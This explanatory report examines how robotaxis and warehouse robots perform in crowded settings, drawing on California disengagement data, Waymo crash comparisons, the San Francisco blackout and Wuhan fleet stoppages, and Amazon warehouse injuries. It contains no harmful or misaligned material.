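The same place can move from one row to another during a day. Ten more people in a nearly empty station hall may add only ten encounters, but at rush hour they may close the last gaps a robot could pass through.

There is also good evidence that a machine's risk doesn't have to rise as steeply as a human driver's when streets become more difficult. According to Waymo, human drivers generally have higher crash rates in dense parts of cities. Its benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as high. Waymo's own rate was only about a fifth higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). The cities differ in more than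 density, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crowding.

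## What do California's disengagement reports say about busy streets?

California's disengagement reports reveal very little about busy streets, because companies never had to state how busy the streets were. From 2014 until 2026, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each *disengagement*, a switch out of autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety need. When the 2019 figures came out, Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Many people therefore used the figures to rank companies, although they were never suited to that purpose.

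### What companies had to report

California legally defined a disengagement as a case in which the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Each report gave the date, the car, who had ended autonomous mode, the type of road and a description of the cause. Companies were supposed to mention traffic conditions if these helped explain what happened, but the form had no separate entry for traffic or the number of people nearby.

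California did not require companies to report simulations, tests on private roads or tests in other states. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers for driverless rides. When Waymo moved cars from testing to paid service, those cars were no longer covered by the reports. Total test mileage fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) gives Waymo's move as the likely reason. The reports covered less of Waymo's driving while driverless trips in the city were growing, from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024.

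Companies also had a lot of freedom in deciding what to count. Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* describes Waymo's method in 2016. Waymo's test drivers took over many thousands of times a year. The company simulated what the car would have done without the intervention, and reported only the cases in which it would have done something unsafe. That left 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, and in nine of them the car would have hit something or someone. Bosch reported more than 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles.

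Waymo's filter is reasonable, since a nervous driver grabbing the wheel is not a failure of the car, but the result depends on the simulation. If a real cyclist would have swerved in response to the car's next move and the simulated cyclist carries on, the simulation can be wrong about whether the takeover was necessary. This problem is likely to be worse where more people are reacting to the car.

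### The latest figures

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.) Nearly half of those miles had no driver. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* takes these figures for three companies from the DMV's data:

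| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 |

The three companies' miles add up to about 4.7 million, close to the total for tests with a safety driver, so the table probably leaves out driverless tests.

Nuro's rate is 94 times Zoox's. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes a ballot measure by Nuro's partner Uber, presented the figures as evidence that Nuro's cars were not ready for passengers. That may be true, but the DMV says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Nuro's miles per disengagement also fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The totals don't show whether its cars became less reliable or whether the company moved to harder streets, tried out new software or told its drivers to be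 more careful.

The companies with the best figures had objected to the metric for years. In 2019, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported 0.082. Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities and did not distinguish the system from competitors'. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it a "myth" that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, said the metric could make test drivers dangerously reluctant to take over.

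These companies led the ranking they criticised, which makes their criticism more credible. But Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of their objections seemed "disingenuous" because the companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement.

Tesla had a perfect record in 2019. It reported no disengagements after driving a single 12-mile route around its headquarters.

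### How quiet miles improve the average

Claims Journal noted that many disengagements happen in congested urban areas and that they are less common on highways. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a car disengages 0.05 times per 1,000 miles on quiet roads and once per 1,000 miles on busy ones. If a company drives a fraction $q$ of its miles on quiet roads, it will report an average rate of

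$$0.05\,q + 1\,(1-q)$$

Two companies test this same car:

| | Quiet miles | Busy miles | Reported rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 95% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Company B | 20% | 80% | 0.81 |

Company B looks eight times worse, although the cars are identical. If B's engineers then halve the disengagement rate on busy streets, B's reported rate falls to 0.41. That is still four times A's, even though B now has the better car.

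Company A's average also hides how much more frequent disengagements are on busy streets. In 100,000 miles, it would have about five disengagements on 95,000 quiet miles and another five on only 5,000 busy ones. Separate totals for quiet and busy streets would show this, but California published a single total.

Even separate totals for busy streets would not prove that crowds cause the car to fail. Busy streets also have more junctions, parked vehicles and roadworks, and test drivers may be quicker to take over when people are around.

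### What federal researchers could extract

The US Department of Transportation study *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) used the written descriptions in 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 to sort them by cause. Where the cause was known, the most common, at about 24%, was the car misjudging what another road user would do. Another 8% involved a failure to give way. This suggests that other people's movements were a major source of difficulty.

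But Apple filed roughly 3,400 of the reports behind the 24%, or about 97% of them. It filed 73% of all disengagement reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The study attributes a quarter of Apple's 2022 reports and 60% of its 2023 reports to misjudging other road users. Among the other companies, the share was around 2%. Apple's software may have been unusually bad at prediction, or its drivers may have used one standard phrase for many different events.

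The 8,216 reports from 2022 contained only 238 different descriptions. Safety drivers chose their words from prompts that the companies supplied, and these prompts changed between the two years. Khan and colleagues had to infer from these descriptions how the car and other road users had interacted. They had planned a category for failures of communication with other road users, but dropped it because the descriptions lacked the necessary information.

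Some of the 2022 descriptions included enough detail to reconstruct the traffic situation, and from these the researchers identified 12 kinds. Examples include a human driver cutting in, a bus merging in front of the car and a truck turning across several lanes. Only one kind involves a pedestrian, who is walking alongside the road, and none involves a group of people. Groups may have been present in many of the other cases, but the reports aren't detailed enough to show how often.

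Human drivers started about 86% of the disengagements, in many cases because they had been told to take over whenever they had any doubt. This is the right policy for a test on a public road, but if the driver takes over as a crowd steps off the kerb, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. A disengagement in a crowd can therefore be a failure that the driver prevented or a situation that the car would have handled well.

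### Driverless cars that stopped in San Francisco

By 2023, Cruise and Waymo were running cars in San Francisco without anyone in the driver's seat. When one of these cars stopped unexpectedly during paid service and blocked the street, the company did not have to file a disengagement report.

The city kept its own records instead. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) counted almost 600 reported incidents since driverless operations began in *CPUC Status Conference*, a presentation that the city's fire, police and transport officials gave to state regulators in August 2023. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, including cars that blocked the way to an emergency, obstructed a fire station or drove into an area where crews were working. Stops lasted from minutes to hours. The officials believed this was only a fraction of the total, because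 neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped.

These records include how the failure affected other people, which disengagement reports leave out. People can die when a car stops in front of a fire engine. The presentation also describes a police or traffic officer directing vehicles at a junction, who can't safely walk away to discuss one stuck car with a remote adviser. A human driver would probably respond to a wave of the hand.

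The records are much weaker as evidence that crowds make cars stop. In January 2023, the county transportation authority told regulators that incidents were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on streets with buses, bicycle routes or many serious crashes. However, most of the reports came from late at night, when those streets were relatively empty. The cars may also have driven more often on those streets, and people there may have been more likely to notice and report incidents. The city could not calculate an incident rate because it did not have the number of miles driven on each street at each hour. City officials had a reason to emphasise the problem because they wanted regulators to slow the companies' expansion, but Cruise and Waymo could have corrected any exaggeration by publishing their own counts.

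### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, eight weeks after that presentation, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She remained pinned under it until emergency crews arrived.

The collision was an interaction failure because it depended on the actions of the pedestrian, the human driver and the Cruise car. The human driver's car threw the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, which then dragged her. But the dragging may have resulted from a fault that the Cruise car already had. Engineers could test whether a car moves off with somebody trapped underneath by using one dummy on an empty track. They are unlikely to think of that test if the pedestrian in their scenarios always walks into the road and the scenario ends at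 the first impact.

Cruise's disengagement rate gave no warning of this. In 2020, Cruise averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement, just behind Waymo's 29,945 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). If a safety driver had been in the car in October 2023 and had held the brake after the first impact, the event would have counted as one disengagement, just as a cautious takeover on an empty road could.

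No simple rate could have predicted such a rare chain of events, so a low rate is not evidence about events of this kind. There had been other warnings, though. In August 2023, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine.

After the October collision, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit to operate without a human driver over claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the part where the car dragged the woman. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

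### What replaced disengagements

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that abolished disengagement reports. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explained that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. Drivers often took over for routine or discretionary reasons, and the department accepted the industry's argument that other events had a closer connection with safety. Companies now file three other kinds of report, as well as crash reports and monthly mileage:

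| Report | What triggers it | Which cars it covers | What it records about other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the car from driving reliably | Cars in testing with a driver, and in deployment | The cause, which can be the actions of other road users or traffic conditions |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves it | Cars in testing and deployment | Whether it blocks emergency vehicles, and whether other cars from the same company are stuck within 50 metres |
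| Hard braking | The car sheds at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more | Cars in testing only | The type of object that made the car brake, its distance and how fast the gap was closing |

The biggest improvement is that companies must now report immobilisations during paid service. The 50-metre question is also new and will reveal some cases in which several cars from one fleet block a street together. But the definition of an immobilisation doesn't appear to cover a car that blocks a lane for several minutes and then drives away by itself.

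Hard braking matters because the driver behind may not stop in time. The State Assembly cites research in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators examined complaints that Cruise cars braked inappropriately hard, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

The new braking reports cover only roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles an hour, which leaves out many of the crowded city streets where braking is most relevant to pedestrians. The DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads, and that counting harmless stops would make responsive cars look unsafe. A car that brakes for a child should not score worse than one that fails to notice the child. Both reasons are fair, but the DMV could have collected the data from slower streets and published it separately.

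None of these reports records how many people or vehicles were nearby. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, lists "vulnerable road user" among the objects that can trigger braking, but the entry would be the same for one pedestrian as for 40. The department also dropped a proposal that companies describe everything that contributed to each braking event, because that would have taken too much manual work.

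Researchers could estimate how busy the street was by matching the time and coordinates in each report with traffic counts or pedestrian sensor data. The coordinates have four decimal places, which is accurate to about 11 metres. Researchers would still have trouble calculating a disengagement rate for busy streets, because companies report mileage as monthly totals for each car, not by street or hour. Company A and Company B could therefore look as different under the new rules as they did under the old ones.

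The change also removes some information. If a test driver took over because a crossing had become too crowded, but nothing in the car had malfunctioned, the company might previously have reported a disengagement. The new reports have no obvious place for such a case. The loss is probably small, because the old descriptions contained so little. Reporting was due to start 120 days after the rules took effect, so the new data cannot begin before late August 2026.

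### Waymo's crash record on busy streets

The best evidence suggests that Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers on busy streets. The lack of data on crowding doesn't mean that driverless cars do badly there.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It counted crashes regardless of fault, sorted them into 11 types, and compared Waymo's rates with human rates based largely on police records. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. These crashes all involve another party, so their rates are much better evidence about safety on shared streets than the number of times a test driver took over.

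The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. By June 2026, after nearly five times as many miles, Waymo had been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. It had been in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected. In San Francisco, its overall injury crash rate was 90% below the human benchmark.

The company adjusts that benchmark in two ways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because comparing downtown robotaxis with drivers in quiet suburbs would be unfair to the robotaxis. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this second adjustment, the reduction in San Francisco would still be about 85%.

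An independent study found a smaller benefit in San Francisco. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers overall and 76% fewer in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

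The evidence that Waymo loses much of its advantage on crowded streets is weak. The institute's figures include crashes without injuries, and the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, which makes them look safer than they are. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), which is otherwise critical of robotaxis, suggests that the low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in deciding which crashes are reportable. The gap between 35% and 90% is therefore mainly a result of which crashes were counted. Both studies found that Waymo did better than human drivers in the city.

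Waymo's smallest statistically significant reduction in injury crashes is in rear-end collisions. It had 88 of these, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. They make up nearly half of its injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Since the institute's study found that Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind in most of the 88. This suggests that the remaining crashes depend heavily on how other drivers respond to the Waymo, though it doesn't make the Waymo responsible. A better automated driver can prevent only some of these crashes.

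The comparison is limited as evidence about crowded streets. It adjusts for where the cars drive but does not measure how many people were around them at the time, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its car, to match the way police count human crashes. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash does not count against the Waymo, just as it would not count against a human driver. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes crashes that Waymos and human drivers can help cause without being hit.

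Crash rates also leave out cars that block a street without hitting anyone. A power cut in December 2025 left Waymo cars stopped across San Francisco, but those stops would have affected Waymo's crash rate only if somebody had run into one of the cars.

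## What happens when a whole robotaxi fleet meets the same disturbance?

A disturbance that one robotaxi could cope with alone may leave many cars stuck when it hits the whole fleet, because they all need help at once. The best-documented example is the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Two mass stoppages in 2026, one in the same city and one in Wuhan, China, looked similar from the street but seem to have had different causes.

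### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, later asked Waymo what had gone wrong. Waymo (2026) replied on 30 January that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

A Waymo car treats an unlit signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks remote assistance (staff who answer a driverless car's questions but don't steer it) to confirm that it can go. Signals began to fail around noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling cars back to their depot because some of its own buildings had lost power too. At about 5 p.m. requests to remote assistance rose far above normal and the answers slowed down.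 Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

During those 11 hours, the cars in the area logged 1,593 *stoppage events*, which California's robotaxi rules define as stops of 120 seconds or more from which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it.

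Waymo told the commission that dark signals did not cause all of these stops, and that some cars were stuck in heavy traffic, behind another stationary vehicle or near people who were driving erratically. It also said it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. These are fair points, but Waymo treats its regular stoppage figures as confidential, so nobody outside the company can subtract the stops that would have happened on a normal Saturday. The commission also asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's reply included no durations.

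Most encounters with dark signals went well. Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the blackout, the company said a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if all 1,593 stoppages had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no stoppage.

The mayor reached a Waymo executive almost immediately, but a fire crew blocked by a car can't rely on the mayor's contacts. The city's emergency services had more trouble getting through. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the emergency management department, told a city hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

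Carroll also said that city crews had to move many of the cars, while Waymo knew of only two that first responders had moved. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials said more than 60 cars were moved by hand. Waymo's percentages imply at most 63 manual retrievals, including cars already parked out of the way. The two sides therefore seem to agree on the total but disagree about how many of the cars firefighters and police moved.

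### Why one car would never have waited

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on an investigation in early 2026, found that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help. The request rates in the following example are therefore assumptions.

Suppose 800 cars each send ten requests an hour, and each request takes one of 70 assistants a minute to answer. That makes 8,000 requests an hour, but the assistants can answer only $70 \times 60 = 4{,}200$, so the backlog initially grows by 3,800 requests an hour.

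It can't grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting doesn't reach the next junction and ask again. The assistants complete 70 answers a minute between them, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer about every 11.4 minutes. Six of those minutes would pass anyway, five while the car drives and one while the assistant deals with its question. The car spends the rest waiting:

$$\frac{800}{70} - 6 \approx 5.4 \text{ minutes}$$

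At any moment about 380 cars, nearly half the fleet, would be standing in the street waiting for an assistant to become free.

A single car would always find a free assistant. A fleet of 400 cars would send 4,000 requests an hour, just within the assistants' capacity, and the average wait would be a few seconds. Doubling the fleet to 800 would raise the average wait to more than five minutes, although the individual cars would be no different. Engineers who tested one car at a dark signal would see it pause briefly and then cross correctly, however many times they repeated the test.

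The assumed rates are too high for the blackout as a whole. At 8,000 requests an hour, the cars would have sent more requests in one hour than the number of dark signals they crossed all day, which was roughly 7,000. But the figure of 70 assistants is also too high. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives it as the number on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout, and it includes the specialists who deal with collisions and the police.

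According to Waymo's 2026 letter to Senator Markey, these assistants served more than 3,000 cars in six cities, and about half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Each can answer only the types of question they are certified for. All 70 were therefore probably never available to San Francisco alone. If 20 had been free to deal with the city's dark signals, they could have answered 1,200 questions an hour. They would have been overloaded if 800 cars had each sent more than 1.5 questions in that hour.

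The letter also gives a reason why so few assistants were usually on duty. Assistants normally answer within seconds, and cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies, so a backlog usually clears partly by itself. At the dark signals, however, the cars waited for a person, according to Waymo's reply to the commission. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

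Assistants can't just hurry through a backlog, because a wrong answer can be dangerous. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

The afternoon of the blackout comes close to a *matched comparison*, the same test run with and without the other parties' influence. Before 5 p.m., the cars had little trouble with dark signals. After 5 p.m., the same fleet faced dark signals while many more cars were asking for help, and some got stuck. This supports the queue for help as the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the sun set at about the same time and traffic probably got worse.

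### Robotaxis in one another's way

A queue for assistance delays cars that may be miles apart, and cars on the same street can also physically block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that images of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing one particular car first, which Smith argues is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

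Suppose car A is stopped at a junction, waiting for help from a remote assistant, and cars B and C are stuck behind it with requests pending too. Answering A would free all three, but an assistant who answers B first wastes time because B still can't move. Waymo's assistants answer one request and then return to a general pool to take the next, which may come from another city, so no assistant watches over a group of cars. Unless the software that assigns requests accounts for which car is blocking which, the assistants can all be busy while the street stays jammed.

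Smith wrote in the days after the blackout and labelled some of this as speculation, including a suggestion that poor queue management could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog, but has not published how it decided which requests to handle first. The problem can also occur without a blackout. Wang's report links to a video in which three Waymos block a residential street. Two appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it detected them.

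Smith also argues that a car waiting for help in a traffic lane isn't driving properly. Engineers grade automated driving by how much it depends on people. At level 4, the car has to reach a reasonably safe state without human help, while level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. On this view, the long queue exposed a weakness in the driving system itself. Engineers could have found it by making one car wait ten minutes for an answer.

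According to Aurora's letter to Senator Markey, its driverless trucks have to remain safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is easier on a road with a wide shoulder than at a city junction full of other stopped cars.

### Stranded cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026). Police reported no injuries, but TechNode (2026) describes several rear-end collisions, emergency buttons that didn't work and customer hotlines that were constantly busy. Rescuers went from car to car to get the passengers out, finishing early the next morning.

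Police suspected a system failure. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers, which triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were.

If that account is right, Wuhan was a correlated failure, in which many cars stopped for one shared reason. Any one of them would have stopped in its lane if it alone had lost its connection, so engineers could have discovered the problem by disconnecting a single car on a test track. The size of the fleet made the consequences much worse, because more cars blocked more lanes and more passengers rang the hotline at once. In San Francisco, by contrast, the cars' requests for help formed a queue, so each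 request lengthened the wait for the others.

Service in Wuhan resumed in August, but only in outlying districts. Industry insiders cited by FintecDaily say it avoided the busy city centre and kept to simpler suburban roads. The Chinese authorities also reacted nationally, suspending robotaxi authorisations for several months before allowing them again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

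### The fireworks jam of 4 July

In San Francisco, crowds watched fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026 and then all tried to leave. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. Some ran out of power and crews had to tow them away, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes a resident who sat in traffic for two hours and people who got out of their cars to shout at the empty vehicles.

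Waymo said the congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. That is probably true, since ordinary drivers were stuck in the same jam. But a car with a flat battery can't leave when the road clears, so the robotaxis probably made the jam last longer. How much longer is unknown, because there is no comparison with the same evening without Waymos. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state about the incident.

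This jam was much easier to predict than the blackout. The city holds fireworks on the same date every year, and any company can work out how much charge a car needs to sit in traffic for a few hours. The problem seems to have been sending dozens of cars into the jam without enough charge or a way out. No published evidence shows that remote assistants were overloaded that night.

At least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks elsewhere during the holiday, and one caught fire. Nobody was hurt. These were driving failures unrelated to the jam, and a test with one car and one firework could have revealed them.

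### Driving or operations?

All three stoppages combined weaknesses in how the cars drove with weaknesses in how the companies ran their fleets:

| Event | Driving | Operations | What a test with one car could have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout | Some cars waited for answers where they blocked traffic | Too few assistants for the surge, a late suspension of service and an overloaded hotline | How a car behaves when the answer is late, but not that answers would be late |
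| Wuhan stoppage | Cars stopped in their lanes, reportedly after losing their connection | A fault that affected many cars at once, and poor access to help | The stop in the lane, but not the busy hotlines |
| San Francisco fireworks | At least two cars drove over lit fireworks | Cars ran out of charge in a jam that was easy to foresee | The reaction to fireworks and the power a car uses in a jam, but not the effect of dozens of stranded cars |

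Operations matter more in the blackout than in the other two cases. Nearly all the stopped cars could still drive, and the service worked until too many cars needed attention.

A fleet can also share a fault in the driving itself. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over two such faults. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. A test with one car and one police officer could reveal the second fault. That fault matters most when many traffic lights fail together, as in the December blackout, when the police had to direct traffic at junctions.

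Shared software lets a company update every car at once, but an update may not fix the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage. At the city hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

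These changes address the right problem. In the example with 800 cars, cutting requests from ten to four per car per hour would reduce the total to 3,200, below the 4,200 that the assistants can answer, so the backlog would disappear without more staff. But they depend on Waymo recognising the outage quickly and on the message reaching the cars. They also deal only with dark signals, and a flood, an earthquake or a large protest could produce a surge of different questions.

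Zoox has a more general safeguard. It told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available, call in more assistants or transfer requests to another centre. This would help with any surge if the company acts before the cars get stuck. Waymo kept running for almost an hour after its requests surged. One of its managers told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, which is a reasonable aim when most of the cars are still moving.

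Waymo has described its changes but has not published a test in which hundreds of cars send requests for help at once. It told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rule-making. It also opposed a fixed response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve.

### Do the new rules require proof for a whole fleet?

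California now limits how long robotaxi companies can take to respond in emergencies. At the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute hold with the law's 30-second limit. A company can easily meet that limit on a quiet day, but the limit protects firefighters in a blackout only if the company has enough staff to answer dozens of calls while its passengers and cars also need help.

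The DMV's April 2026 rules, which abolished disengagement reports, also let local officials send companies an "emergency geofencing message" that marks an area to avoid. According to the law firm Covington, a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area and stay out. The requirement covers the whole fleet, and it could have helped in December if officials had used it before the streets jammed. But a company can meet the deadline while cars that are boxed in by traffic or waiting for an assistant are still in the area.

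Before a company can offer driverless rides in California, it must also drive at least 100,000 test miles and submit a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that its system is safe enough. The DMV can judge what evidence is sufficient, so it could ask how a company would handle 800 simultaneous requests, but Covington's account of the rules doesn't mention any requirement to demonstrate this. Meeting the mileage requirement wouldn't demonstrate it either, because a small fleet can drive 100,000 miles without overloading its assistants.

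Federal regulators have focused on what individual cars do near emergencies. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances or failing to respond to flares and cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that first responders in San Francisco and Austin had told regulators the cars' performance was "backsliding".

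NHTSA asked developers to present solutions at meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement, but the letter doesn't set a test they must pass. A test with one car and a staged emergency scene would reveal many of the failures the letter lists. NHTSA is also developing national performance standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, and these could in principle cover fleets as well as single cars.

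Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June after robotaxis blocked first responders there. The new rules require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). To write an emergency plan, a company has to think about its whole fleet, but a written plan is weaker evidence than a stress test in which the company deliberately overloads its own support.

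China's proposed mandatory national standard, which its drafters completed in June 2026, would address the Wuhan failure most directly. It would require a car to handle the situation by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Regulators could test this on one car at a time. If the car can move out of traffic without help, an overloaded assistance centre matters much less. But if 800 cars pull over at once, they need 800 places to stop, and a test with one car can't show whether a city centre at rush hour has that many.

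## Have robots made crowded warehouses safer?

Warehouse robots also work in large fleets, but a fence can keep most people out of their way. In the main peer-reviewed comparison, Amazon warehouses with robots had fewer injuries that kept people off work than warehouses without them, but many more strains and sprains. The most likely cause of the strains is the pace at which people work when robots bring them the goods, rather than contact with the robots.

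Most of the evidence comes from Amazon, which runs warehouses with and without robots and has to report the injuries at each to the US government.

### Robots behind a fence

Warehouse workers called pickers traditionally walk along the shelves to find each item a customer has ordered. In a robotic warehouse, they stay at one workstation and robots bring the shelves to them. According to a case study from the National Safety Council, a worker at the edge of the robots' area scans new goods and puts them into a "pod", a movable set of shelves about two metres tall. A squat robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it into storage. When somebody orders one of the items, a robot brings the pod to a picker, who takes the item out and sends it on for packing.

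People seldom enter the fenced area, so the robots usually move only among other robots. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon worker whose job was to go in when a toy fell on the floor or the robots got into a traffic jam. She wore a light-up belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change their routes.

Some newer robots work without fences. Amazon's Proteus moves heavy carts across the same floor as employees, and Amazon says the robot does this safely and spares employees from pushing and pulling. The company hasn't published separate injury rates for where Proteus works. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) studies how workers in online retailers' warehouses experience robots that operate alongside them, but it doesn't count injuries. The injury data discussed here mostly predate Proteus, so they are evidence about fenced robots.

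### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The data covered more than 140 warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

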